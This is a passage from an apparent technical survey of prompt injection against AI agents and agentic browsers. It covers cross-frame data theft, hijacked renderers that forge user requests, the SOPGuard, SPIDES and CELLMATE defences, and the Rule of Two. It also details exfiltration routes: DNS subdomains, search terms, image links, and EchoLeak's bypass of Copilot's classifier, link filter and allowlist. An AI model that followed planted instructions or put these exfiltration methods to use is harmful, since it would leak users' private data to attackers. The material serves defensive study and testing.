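The four agents that read frames from other origins could also type, and the data theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe requires both abilities. An attacker's page contains a frame from another website and text asking for a summary that includes the frame. When the user asks the agent to summarise the page, the agent follows the planted text, reads the frame, and types its summary into a form on the attacker's page, and the form submits itself.

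They demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode, and also reversed it, so that a hostile frame took content from the page around it. The reverse is more worrying for most users because many ordinary pages contain advertisements in frames, while sites with private data often refuse to appear in other sites' frames or appear there without the user's login.

Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome's agent had the same abilities but refused the simple planted instructions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried. The two did not look for more effective ones, because other researchers regularly publish new injections for these products. They concluded that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, which depends partly on the model's training.

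That conclusion does not apply equally to every product. Firefox sends its chatbot only the text of the outer page, after the user clicks a button, and the user can read the whole request. An injection could corrupt the summary but could not make the chatbot type into a website. This protection depends on leaving out most of what people want from an agent. Atlas in its ordinary mode is a less certain exception. It sometimes included text from frames in early trials and consistently left it out in later ones, so the limit may come from the model's training rather than from what the browser gives it.

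The Claude for Chrome extension has permission to work on every website, and it could run new scripts inside pages, including frames from other origins. An attacker who controlled it could act as the site itself. Chat memory can also mix up sources without any injection. After visiting several test pages on which a fictional Alice named animals she liked, Comet could list all the animals. So if a user once opened a fake bank page, the agent might give them the fake bank's phone number when they ask for the real one.

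### What the vendors did

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what Roesner and Kohlbrenner called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That objection has some force, since the researchers tested whether Atlas would follow the page's instructions by asking it to follow them. But a complete attack would add only the wording that gets the model to follow the page without being asked, and the demonstration showed that the browser does nothing to stop the data once the model does so. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to print. The paper advised people to avoid agentic browsers for now, while the researchers' website, updated in April 2026, recommended caution and gave its strongest warning about Claude for Chrome.

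These products change quickly. Chrome's agent gained the ability to type during the weeks of testing, so the table above describes only a few weeks in early 2026. Later tests do not suggest that the problem went away. In the June paper *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used handwritten planted instructions to get Atlas to copy private data from one site to another in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in roughly 60% to 67% of runs, depending on which company's model it used.

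Google had published a design for this problem before the tests, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which appeared in December, shortly before auto browse became available. Each task has a read-only list of origins, whose pages the agent can read, and a read-write list, on whose pages it can also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, the model does not receive the frame. A gating function decides which origins belong on the lists. It does not receive any web content, so a page's content cannot directly influence its decisions.

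Suppose a user asks Chrome to buy the ingredients for a leek soup listed on a recipe site. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and the grocer on the read-write list. If a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the user's webmail, the planning model may propose it, but the gating function decides from the user's request alone and should refuse. Chrome also allows only known public web addresses, so that the model cannot leak data by making one up.

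Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planning model proposes. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action, but no page text, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the planning model tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. This design borrows from the two-model pattern, but the model that reads the page still does the planning.

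Because the critic does not see the page, it is protected from planted text but can also miss that text's influence on the planning model. If a comment claims that the soup needs a particular brand of stock cube, the planning model may add it to the basket, and the critic would probably not reject such an ordinary ingredient. The lists have a similar limit. If a user wants help comparing an insurance renewal in their email with offers on a comparison site, the agent needs to read the email and type on the site. Text planted on the site could then ask for details from the email, and the lists would allow the agent to enter them. The lists protect only the sites outside the task, though that is still a real gain.

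Chrome's first release also implemented only part of the design. Parker says it tracked only the read-write list, and that Google would add the rest after seeing how people used it. This may be why Chrome's agent read frames from other origins in the tests a few weeks later. Someone assessing Chrome should check which of the two lists the current version enforces, because that determines whether a hostile advertisement can reach the model.

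### When the page has taken over its own process

All of these attacks work through the model. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 study led from the South Korean university KAIST, Lee, Keum and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker has gone further and taken over the renderer process that displays the hostile page. In an ordinary browser, Site Isolation still protects other websites, and the attacker needs a second flaw to get out of the process. Between 2023 and 2025, at least one Chrome flaw that allowed such a takeover became public every two months on average.

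The researchers examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions with agents. In all of them, a separate background program received the user's requests and communicated with the language model. This separation kept the model away from untrusted pages. But the background program also accepted messages from renderers, the processes that display pages, because it needed the pages' content. It did not check which process had sent which kind of message. A hijacked renderer could send a message that looked like a new request from the user, and the agent would carry it out with access to every site where the user was logged in.

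This attack worked on eight of the nine products, all except WebPilot, which could only summarise pages. In one demonstration, the agent opened a conference's submission site, read the victim's unpublished paper and sent its abstract to the attacker. In another attack, the hijacked renderer requested the agent's stored data, and all nine products returned some of it, such as chat histories, email addresses or the keys used to pay for the language model.

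The researchers ran the attacks on an old version of Chromium with known flaws, so the results do not show that up-to-date browsers are vulnerable. They also left out Atlas, Comet and Chrome's own agent, whose code is not public. Still, the study is useful because the vulnerability it found has a complete fix. The browser's main process labels each message with the origin it came from, and a hijacked renderer cannot alter the label. The background program only has to check that a new request came from its own panel, which takes a few lines of code, and operators can demand this fix now.

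### Measuring leaks between sites

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench to measure how often data leaks between sites. It pairs ten kinds of website that hold private data, such as banks, webmail and pharmacies, with five where an agent might write, such as Reddit, GitHub and Google Forms, giving 50 combinations. In each run, the user first gives the agent a task on the private site that involves personal information, then an ordinary task on the other site, where an attacker has planted an instruction. The run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data that the attacker asked for.

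Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers, and ran the three open-source ones 100 times per combination. Leak rates depended heavily on the site where the agent wrote. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private site. It leaked to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten private sites. A form's owner writes all of its text, and forms exist to collect information, so a request for personal details probably looks normal there. When the researchers had a program repeatedly rewrite the planted text and keep the versions that worked best, leaks to Reddit rose to between 31% and 73% of runs.

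They also tested whether an agent would leak data without any attack. The user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a box on it, and the page contained a frame showing private data from another site. The agent leaked data in every run, with all three models and nine combinations of sites. The result is alarming, but the case is narrow, because the user had asked for a summary of everything on the page and real webmail would usually refuse to appear in such a frame. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted text, it leaked nothing. The figures for planted instructions are therefore more worrying for most users.

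### A same-origin rule for agents

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, applies the same-origin policy to the agent's reading and writing. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up where the text came from. If any of it came from a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user to approve the transfer. Approving it is in effect the same as copying and pasting the text by hand.

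Text that the agent writes itself, such as a summary or an average, is hard to label. FIDES labels it according to everything the agent has read so far, which would cause constant interruptions on the web. An agent that had checked the weather in the morning would need permission to write anything on any other site for the rest of the session. SOPGuard instead prompts the model to identify which of the stored texts it used, and labels the result with their origins.

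The researchers scored each answer by dividing the number of origins in both the model's list and the correct list by the number in either list, so a perfect answer scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 when the agent had read pages from up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did less well.

SOPGuard reduced the leak rate on the benchmark to 0.00, both with planted instructions and with frames. The agent completed about as many tasks as before but took 2.07% to 5.79% longer.

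Asking the model gives the attacker a second target, though. Planted text could try to make the model answer that the words it is about to type came only from the current page, so SOPGuard would detect no crossing. When the researchers tried this on 100 test cases, handwritten attempts achieved almost nothing, and repeated automatic rewriting raised the leak rate slightly but took many more tries. They accept that a better attack may exist. The rate of 0.00 also depends on the user refusing every bad request, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

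### Is a same-origin rule the right one?

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that a same-origin rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe agent. Their examples come from MicroNet, 28 linked websites they built for testing.

In the first example, a stranger sends the user a direct message on a social network, with a hidden instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. Because both pages are on the same social network, they have the same origin, and SOPGuard never asked the user about the transfer. The address became public in all 25 runs. A script from another website could not have done this, but the same-origin policy has never separated a site's private pages from its public ones. The site has to do that itself, and to the site this change looks like a logged-in user editing their own profile.

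The other example is harmless. The user wants to know whether a loudspeaker on a deals website is cheaper than usual, so the agent has to type the product's name into a shopping search engine. SOPGuard required approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES, the system that Zverev and colleagues propose instead, required none in 21 of the runs.

SPIDES applies FIDES's rules for combining labels to web pages. Each website's operator gives the parts of its pages two labels, one for whether the operator vouches for the text and one for which origins may receive it. Reviews and direct messages are untrusted, and a saved address might be for the user and that site only. The software hides the untrusted and private parts, and the agent can question a quarantined model about them, as with masking. The agent can also open a hidden part, but if that part is untrusted, everything the agent does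 afterwards counts as untrusted.

A browser gives an agent only general tools such as clicking, and a click may open a menu or delete an account. SPIDES therefore bases its decisions on the kind of action and the site where it happens. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, which must include every site where they have an account.

| What the agent wants to do | When SPIDES allows it without asking |
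|---|---|
| Look at the page | Always |
| Type into a box or choose an option, without submitting | If nothing untrusted influenced the action, or if the site may receive the data |
| Click, submit or open a page on a trusted site | If nothing untrusted influenced the action |
| Click, submit or open a page on any other site | If nothing untrusted influenced the action, or if the site may receive the data |
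| Run its own code in the page | Never |

The recovery email example shows how the rows work together. If the agent opens the stranger's message, its later actions count as untrusted. It may still type the address into the profile box, because the network already has it. But to publish the address, the agent must click "Save changes" on a trusted site, which SPIDES allows only with the user's approval. The attempt to disclose the address failed in all 25 runs.

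SPIDES relies on sites saving changes only after a click. A site that saved each change as the user typed would publish the address before SPIDES could refuse the click. Many online editors save as people type, so an operator using this design would need to treat typing on those sites like clicking.

### Why SOPGuard scored so differently

MicroNet has 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need the agent to move information between sites. Zverev and colleagues ran it with five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the model, between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, and none succeeded against SPIDES. Between 4.6% and 6.8% succeeded against the masking method of Nikolić and colleagues, which hides untrusted text but doesn't label the answers that come back.

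SOPGuard's 0.00 on one benchmark and more than 50% on the other look contradictory, but the two teams were measuring different things.

| | SOPBench | MicroNet |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The team behind SOPGuard | The team behind SPIDES |
| Attacks | Leaks from one site to another | Leaks and unwanted actions, within a site or between sites |
| What the planted text has to do | Persuade the model | In most attacks, only reach the model |
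| Successful attacks against SOPGuard | None | 53.2% to 73.2% |
| Successful attacks against SPIDES | Not tested | None |

Most of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. Half of the 56 attacks in MicroNet try to make the agent do something harmful, such as place an order, without leaking any data. Another 11 leak data within a single site. The remaining 17 move private data from one site to another, which is what SOPGuard checks for. A defence that stopped all 17 and nothing else would let through about 70% of the total, close to what the researchers found. So the result mostly reflects how many attacks fall outside SOPGuard's scope, and is weak evidence of how well it stops the attacks it checks for.

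MicroNet also assumed a stronger attacker than SOPBench, where an injection had to persuade a real model. Once a planted instruction reached the main model in MicroNet, the researchers replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's, so they tested only what the surrounding software then allowed. This worst-case assumption overstates how often an ordinary injection would work, but it is a sensible basis for a guarantee. Six of the attacks planted false information instead of instructions, and for those the researchers let the models respond normally.

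### What SPIDES costs the user

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. Compared with the same model without a defence, the largest drop was with GPT-5.6 Terra, from about 88% to 77%. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES did better than no defence, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some tasks when they detected login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid the login details from the main model. That gain doesn't reflect SPIDES's value as a defence, and would disappear if Anthropic changed its filters.

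SPIDES also asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. When the other defences had to ask for every approval they needed to match SPIDES's protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than either SOPGuard or masking if the user would answer no more than eight requests. That comparison is fair, but SPIDES users would still answer almost two requests per task. The tests assumed that users always tell good requests from bad ones. The cost of running the models roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

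The main obstacle is labelling. As with FIDES, the researchers did it themselves, which is one reason for the perfect score, but on the real web SPIDES needs each site's operator to do it. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for blind users. Content Security Policy is a less hopeful comparison, because most sites still lack it even though it protects their own visitors.

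Sites without labels are a problem even for a careful user, because SPIDES treats unlabelled text on any site in the trusted list as trusted and public. If a user added a forum to the list because they had an account there, before the forum had labelled its comments, SPIDES would treat every comment on it as trusted. Windows has the same weakness with unmarked files. Leaving the forum off the list also causes a problem, because SPIDES then treats the user's private messages there as public. An operator who builds on this design could treat unlabelled text on trusted sites as untrusted and private by default, and accept more approval requests until the sites add labels.

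Even correct labels name origins as the permitted readers, so they can't distinguish a private message to a friend from one to a stranger on the same social network. Iqbal's measurements of popular pages suggest that scripts from other companies are also a danger. An advertiser's script that runs with the site's authority could mark its own text as trusted, and SPIDES leaves that problem to other defences.

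### Testing a browser agent for this

Anyone assessing an agentic browser can repeat much of this work with a few harmless pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages, which need two domains that the tester controls. The tester puts a made-up secret on a page at one domain, displays that page in a frame on the other, and asks the agent for a summary. If the secret appears in the summary, the agent reads across origins. Only its resistance to injection then protects the data, unless the vendor can point to a check on where the agent may write.

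The tester should then put a made-up secret and a public comment box on separate pages of one domain, because a product that passes the first test may still fail this one. If a planted note asks the agent to copy the secret into the box and it does so without asking for approval, it has no defence within a site. For sites such as webmail and social networks, where private pages and strangers' text share one origin, this result matters more than the first.

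## Confining what a misled program or agent can reach

Markers, labels and origin checks all let some attacks through, so engineers also plan for a program that is already doing what an attacker wants. They usually run the program in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach even if someone has taken it over. A sandbox can protect a computer from a misled AI agent much as it protects one from a hostile web page. It protects the owner's mailbox or bank account less well, because the agent needs access to them to do its job.

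### Java applets and ActiveX controls

In 1995 and 1996, software makers introduced two ways to run a stranger's program inside a web page. One was Java applets, from Sun Microsystems, which ran in a restricted environment. The browser downloaded and started applets without the user's approval, and sometimes without the user knowing, according to *The Base Java Security Model* in *Securing Java*. Approval wasn't required because the restrictions were supposed to keep applets from doing harm. In the test version of Netscape Navigator 2, an applet could not read a file, or even check whether it existed, unless the file was on an approved list.

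Microsoft's ActiveX controls were ordinary Windows programs that a page could include. Once a control started, it could do anything the user could. The protection came before it ran, when a signing system called Authenticode showed the user who had signed the control and let the user accept or refuse it. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Authenticode was meant to ensure accountability rather than security. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it failed to ensure even accountability. A control with full rights could, for example, delete the evidence of what it had done.

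In early 1997, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated a control that looked for the accounting program Quicken and added a bank transfer to its pending payments. The user would then send the transfer to the bank along with the real payments.

According to Felten's slides, *Java Security*, the risk with Java was that hostile code would break out of the sandbox, while the risk with ActiveX was that users would trust too many programs. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, asked whether either design would be secure if programmers fixed every bug. ActiveX would not, because a hostile control needed no bug to do harm.

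Java had a better design but many bugs. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) found a significant number of flaws in the Java language and in the two browsers that supported it. Some were coding errors, and others came from unintended interactions between browser features. From 1997, Java also let signed applets leave the sandbox. At first this lifted all restrictions at once, so users who accepted a signature took the same risk as with ActiveX.

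### The Chromium sandbox

By 2008, attackers did not need applets or controls, because they could exploit the many bugs in the code that displays web pages. Google's developers wrote in *A new approach to browser security* (Chromium Blog, 2008) that perfect code was almost impossible in a project as large as a browser. Most browsers ran as a single program with the user's full rights, so a bug in the part that decoded images could give an attacker access to the user's files.

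*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) described a browser in two parts. The rendering engine interprets pages, runs their scripts and decodes their images. The browser kernel handles files, the network, saved passwords and the windows on the screen. On Windows, the rendering engine runs with so few rights that nearly every attempt to open a file fails. The engine has to request outside resources from the kernel, which checks each request.

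The kernel lets a rendering engine upload only files the user has chosen. When a user attaches a photo to a webmail message, the kernel displays the window for choosing a file and treats the user's choice as permission for that engine to upload the photo. The user grants only the permission the task needs, simply by attaching the photo. A hijacked engine cannot add the user's tax return, because the user never picked it.

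To estimate how much the design would help, Barth and colleagues took the 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed between July 2007 and July 2008, and tried to work out where each would have been in Chromium. Fifty-four of the flaws let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The sandbox would have contained 38 of those 54 (70.4%) because they would have been in the rendering engine. Another 11 would have been in the kernel. The researchers could not place the remaining five, four of which involved ActiveX.

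A bigger sandbox would not have helped much with the 11 kernel flaws, because eight came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and some part of a browser always has to deal with the operating system. The three researchers, who worked for Google, accept that counting flaws is a crude measure, since one entry in the public list can cover 20 or 30 bugs.

The sandbox protected the user's computer from the web but did not protect websites from each other. A hijacked engine could read every site's cookies until Site Isolation arrived ten years later. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. Shortly before the first release, the team found a bug that let a hostile page fetch content it should not have been able to read. The kernel blocked the page's requests for files on the user's disk but still fetched pages from other websites.

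It also matters which actions a sandbox blocks. Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista already had a restricted mode that stopped a hijacked browser from writing to the user's files, but the browser could still read them and send them out.

### Protected View

Microsoft gave Office 2010 a similar enclosure called Protected View. When someone opens a file that has the Mark of the Web, Word displays it in a separate process with very few rights. The user can read the document but not edit it, and its macros do not run. If the file exploits a bug in Word, the attacker gains control of that process but not of the user's other documents.

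Protected View works because reading a document requires very few permissions. When the user clicks "Enable Editing", the confinement ends and Word opens the file with the user's normal rights.

For an agent, the closest equivalent to Protected View is the quarantined model in two-model designs, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An operator can use it for any task that ends with a summary on the user's screen. Both approaches run into difficulty when the user wants to do something with the document's contents.

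### The confused deputy

Many operators run their agents in a container, which keeps a program's files and processes apart from the rest of the computer, or in a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer. If a planted instruction makes the agent install malicious software or delete files, the damage stays inside, and the operator can delete the container or virtual machine. This protection is useful, especially for agents that write and run code.

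Confining an agent to a container does not protect the user's mail if the mail is on a server and the agent has the login. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads new messages, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. A spam message instructs it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Email-Bot can do this without leaving its container, using only the permissions it needs for its ordinary work. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), likewise says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

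Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and named it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a directory that also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not, and it had no way to tell whose permission it was using.

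In cross-site request forgery, the browser is the deputy. In 2008, William Zeller and Felten showed that a hostile page could use a visitor's browser to move money out of an ING Direct bank account. Site owners now defend against this by putting secret codes in their forms, and Chrome and some other browsers withhold login cookies by default from most requests that another site starts.

These fixes do not help when the deputy is an agent, because the agent opens the bank's own page and submits the bank's own form, including the secret code. Chromium's upload window has the same weakness. The browser kernel treats choosing a file as the user's permission to upload it, but if an agent operates the window, an attacker may have determined the choice.

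### Four zones and the paths between them

In January 2026 the security consultancy Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which offers a way to map where an agent in a browser can cause harm. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages. It then lists four paths by which data can cross between zones without enough control.

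| Path | Name in the analysis | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to chat | INJECTION | A planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| User's websites to chat | CTX_IN | The agent opened a site where the user was logged in and read the user's name |
| Chat to user's websites | REV_CTX_IN | The agent opened a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account |
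| Chat to internet | CTX_OUT | The agent opened a web address that contained data from the chat |

An attacker can do more harm by combining these paths. Planted text alone can mislead the user. If the agent can also open web addresses, the attacker can steal the conversation, and if it can read sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can steal from those as well. The login link is less obviously dangerous, but it can switch the user to an account that the attacker can read, and a user who does not notice may type private information into it.

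The consultants also got data out when the agent could contact only approved sites. They had it request a made-up subdomain of a site such as Wikipedia, with the stolen word as the first part of the address. The computer still has to look up the address, and anyone who can see unencrypted lookups on the network can read the word. They also put stolen data in a Google search next to rare terms, because the owner of a page containing those terms can see which searches led to it.

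Trail of Bits gives no success rates. It also does not name the browsers it tested, because the vendors declined to coordinate on publishing the flaws. The analysis therefore shows what was possible but does not help anyone choose a browser.

One proposed remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies or history. The agent then cannot read or change the user's accounts, or do tasks that need a login, unless the user logs in again in that browser.

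Another is a rule based on how many sites the agent has read. An agent that has read nothing may contact any site, an agent that has read one site may contact only that site, and an agent that has read two or more may contact none. Unlike SOPGuard, which relies on a model to identify which sources it used, this rule needs no judgement from the model. It is also much stricter, and would stop an agent from going from a recipe site to a grocer's site, which Chrome's lists of origins allow.

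### Checking requests against the task

Chrome's lists and the Trail of Bits rule both apply to whole sites. An agent that has to comment on a bug report in GitLab needs access to the site but has no reason to delete projects there. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox that makes this distinction.

Confining an agent by restricting what it may click is hard, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it. Rules about navigation are also easy to get around. In an early experiment, researchers blocked an agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

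CELLMATE checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. No matter what the agent clicks, an order goes through only when the browser sends a request to place it. The site's owner publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists what each type of request does, such as "view the cart" or "place an order". The owner or another trusted party also writes policies, such as one that permits an order up to a certain price.

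A user might ask the agent to look at their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. A language model that sees only the user's words and the list of policies picks the smallest sufficient set, which here is permission to view the cart and to place an order of up to $50. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension refuses every other listed action. A misled agent could still place two orders of $49, but CELLMATE can prevent this by counting the orders.

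The researchers tested three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on choosing policies for shopping, travel and programming sites. Each model chose correctly for more than 94% of the tasks in each group. On shopping tasks that also needed a figure, such as a price limit, accuracy was as low as 81%. Some mistakes only make the agent less useful, but others give it permissions it does not need. A user who confirms the policies without reading them would miss these mistakes.

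The security test of CELLMATE used two GitLab tasks, commenting on a bug report and upvoting one. Scripts replaced the agent and carried out 12 attacks directly, as if the attacker had complete control. The attacks included deleting projects and adding the attacker's login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12 and increased page load times by 7.25% to 15%. The test shows that the enforcement works, but it included no attacks that used only actions the policy allowed.

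An agent with permission to comment can also paste a secret into a comment, and CELLMATE does not check what comments contain. Stopping this requires labels that follow the data, as in FIDES. CELLMATE also depends on site owners to publish the lists of requests, and only the model's own resistance can stop an attack that uses an unlisted action. The researchers wrote the GitLab list by hand, and it covered 51 actions.

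Some developers prefer specialised agents to general-purpose ones. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues for specialised tools whose limits are enforced by ordinary code, because he considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email and bank accounts. Vardanyan's company makes a specialised agent, so this is partly a sales argument, but limits are easier to write for narrow tools. For example, a tool that can only file expense claims needs a much shorter policy than a browser.

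### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An operator without lists or labels can still decide which abilities to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. To steal data, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry instructions to the agent, private data for the agent to read, and external communication to send that data out.

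Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, extends this idea. Its authors also drew on a rule for Chromium's programmers, who should not write code that handles untrusted input in a language prone to memory bugs and run it outside a sandbox. Two of these are acceptable, but all three are not. For agents, Meta's three properties are:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
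- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as deleting a file or placing an order, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session, which ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

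Meta sorts three imaginary agents as follows.

| Property | Travel assistant | Web researcher | Internal coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Yes, it searches the web | Yes, it reads any page | Restricted: software filters data by who wrote it |
| B: sensitive systems or private data | Yes, it has the user's details for bookings | Restricted: its browser has no saved logins, and it gets little private information beyond the request | Yes, it works on live company systems |
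| C: changing state or communicating | Restricted: the user confirms every booking or payment, and it opens only addresses from trusted sources | Yes, it fills in forms and sends requests to any site | Yes, it changes those systems |

Sorting the agents this way shows which restriction each one depends on, and therefore what to test. The travel assistant is safe only while the user reads the confirmations. Even then, a planted review can make it recommend a bad hotel, and Meta says the rule does not cover such misinformation. The web researcher can leak anything private that the user includes in the request, because it reads strangers' text and can contact any site.

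The coding agent has the most fragile restriction. A filter that checks who added a file will accept one that a trusted employee partly copied from a public forum. Windows files lose the Mark of the Web in much the same way.

Email-Bot has all three properties, and Meta describes a way to remove each. The bot could read only messages from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no real mail, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. The test environment can't help someone with their real mail, so in practice the operator has to choose between the other two.

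The rule works only if operators read "sensitive systems" broadly. Suppose an agent reads forum comments and can post under the user's name, but has no access to private messages. An operator might count only A and C and let the agent run unsupervised. A planted comment could then make it post something defamatory. The operator should count the account itself as sensitive, because other people will hold the user responsible for the posts.

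Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. An agent might research on the web and then gain access to internal systems, provided the software first permanently cuts off its outside communication. Any planted text stays in the agent's context after the switch, so the agent may still reach wrong conclusions, but it can no longer send anything out.

### Links and images as ways out

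An agent may be able to send data out even without a tool for doing so. Most chat windows display links and images from the model's answers. Loading an image sends any data in its address to whoever runs the server, as in the Google Drive case that Schneier described. A link does the same once the user clicks it.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that researchers found in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The link looked harmless because the characters that held the data were invisible. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had a similar problem, and Amazon stopped displaying links in it.

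Willison lists more than a dozen products that had this kind of flaw between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. He notes that vendors nearly always fixed the flaws by blocking the routes by which data could leave, since they could not stop the model from following planted instructions. This works for a single product with a few such routes, but people who connect tools from different suppliers have to find the routes themselves.

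Attackers can also use an agent's built-in browser to steal data. Willison describes a finding by the security company PromptArmor about Antigravity, Google's tool for programmers. Text in a one-pixel font on a web page could make the agent collect passwords and code from the user's files, then send them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

A vendor can let the browser load images only from an allowlist of sites, instead of removing images altogether. Content Security Policy, which many sites use to restrict scripts, can restrict images in the same way. Microsoft had such an allowlist for Copilot when researchers found EchoLeak.

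### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, a security company's research team, reported the EchoLeak attack to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack let anyone who could email an employee steal data through that employee's Copilot. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail, files and chats and giving the relevant passages to the model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, describes how the attack got past each defence.

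| Stage | Defence in the way | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email arrives with hidden instructions | A classifier that detects prompt injection | The instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI |
| The employee asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email | Nothing kept outside mail apart from internal files | The email had sections on many common office topics, so it matched many questions |
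| The model puts the most sensitive data it can see into a web address | A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing a link |
| The address appears as an image, which the browser loads without a click | An allowlist of sites for images | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on |
| The answer does not name the email as a source | Copilot's references to its sources | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

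The allowlist blocked the researchers' first attempt because their own server was not on it. They searched its nearly thirty entries for a service that would contact their server for them. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company websites, had one, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service had no such condition and would fetch any web address included in a request.

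The browser requested an image from the Teams service, which the policy allowed, and the Teams service then sent a request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy controlled only which servers the browser could contact, not what those servers did next. Weichselbaum and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2016 in policies for scripts, which attackers got around by using services on approved hosts.

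EchoLeak had two confused deputies, because Copilot and the Teams service each used a trusted position on behalf of a stranger. Ravia similarly compares the model to a program on a Unix system that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a working AI product. The attack was a demonstration by researchers, and neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs knew of any customer who had lost data. People often call it "zero-click" because the victim did not need to open the email or click anything, but the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

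### Narrowing the exits

Closing one exit does not prevent every leak, and Microsoft has since fixed other flaws that could make Copilot disclose information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes one from October 2025, also with a severity of 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes another from March 2026, with a severity of 7.1. Both entries report no known attacks and do not explain how data could get out, so these flaws may have had little in common with EchoLeak.

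The simplest measure is to stop the chat window from loading any image whose address the model wrote. Reddy and Gujral also recommend stricter allowlists and a barrier between outside mail and internal documents. The barrier would have stopped EchoLeak earlier, because the model would not have received the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets together. It would also prevent Copilot from answering a question that depends on both a customer's email and an internal price list.

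An operator who needs an allowlist should list complete addresses rather than whole hosts, since a host may include a service like the one in Teams. The surrounding software should also build each address from fixed parts, so that the model cannot add data to it.

An agent that can open only a fixed list of complete addresses can still leak a small secret. If an attacker gets ten harmless pages onto the list, one for each digit, a misled agent could open them in the order of a six-digit login code, and the attacker could read the code from the server's records. Limiting the number of requests slows such a leak, which helps protect a long document. A six-digit code takes only six requests, so the operator would have to keep it out of any session that reads strangers' text.

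## Asking the user, or blocking by default

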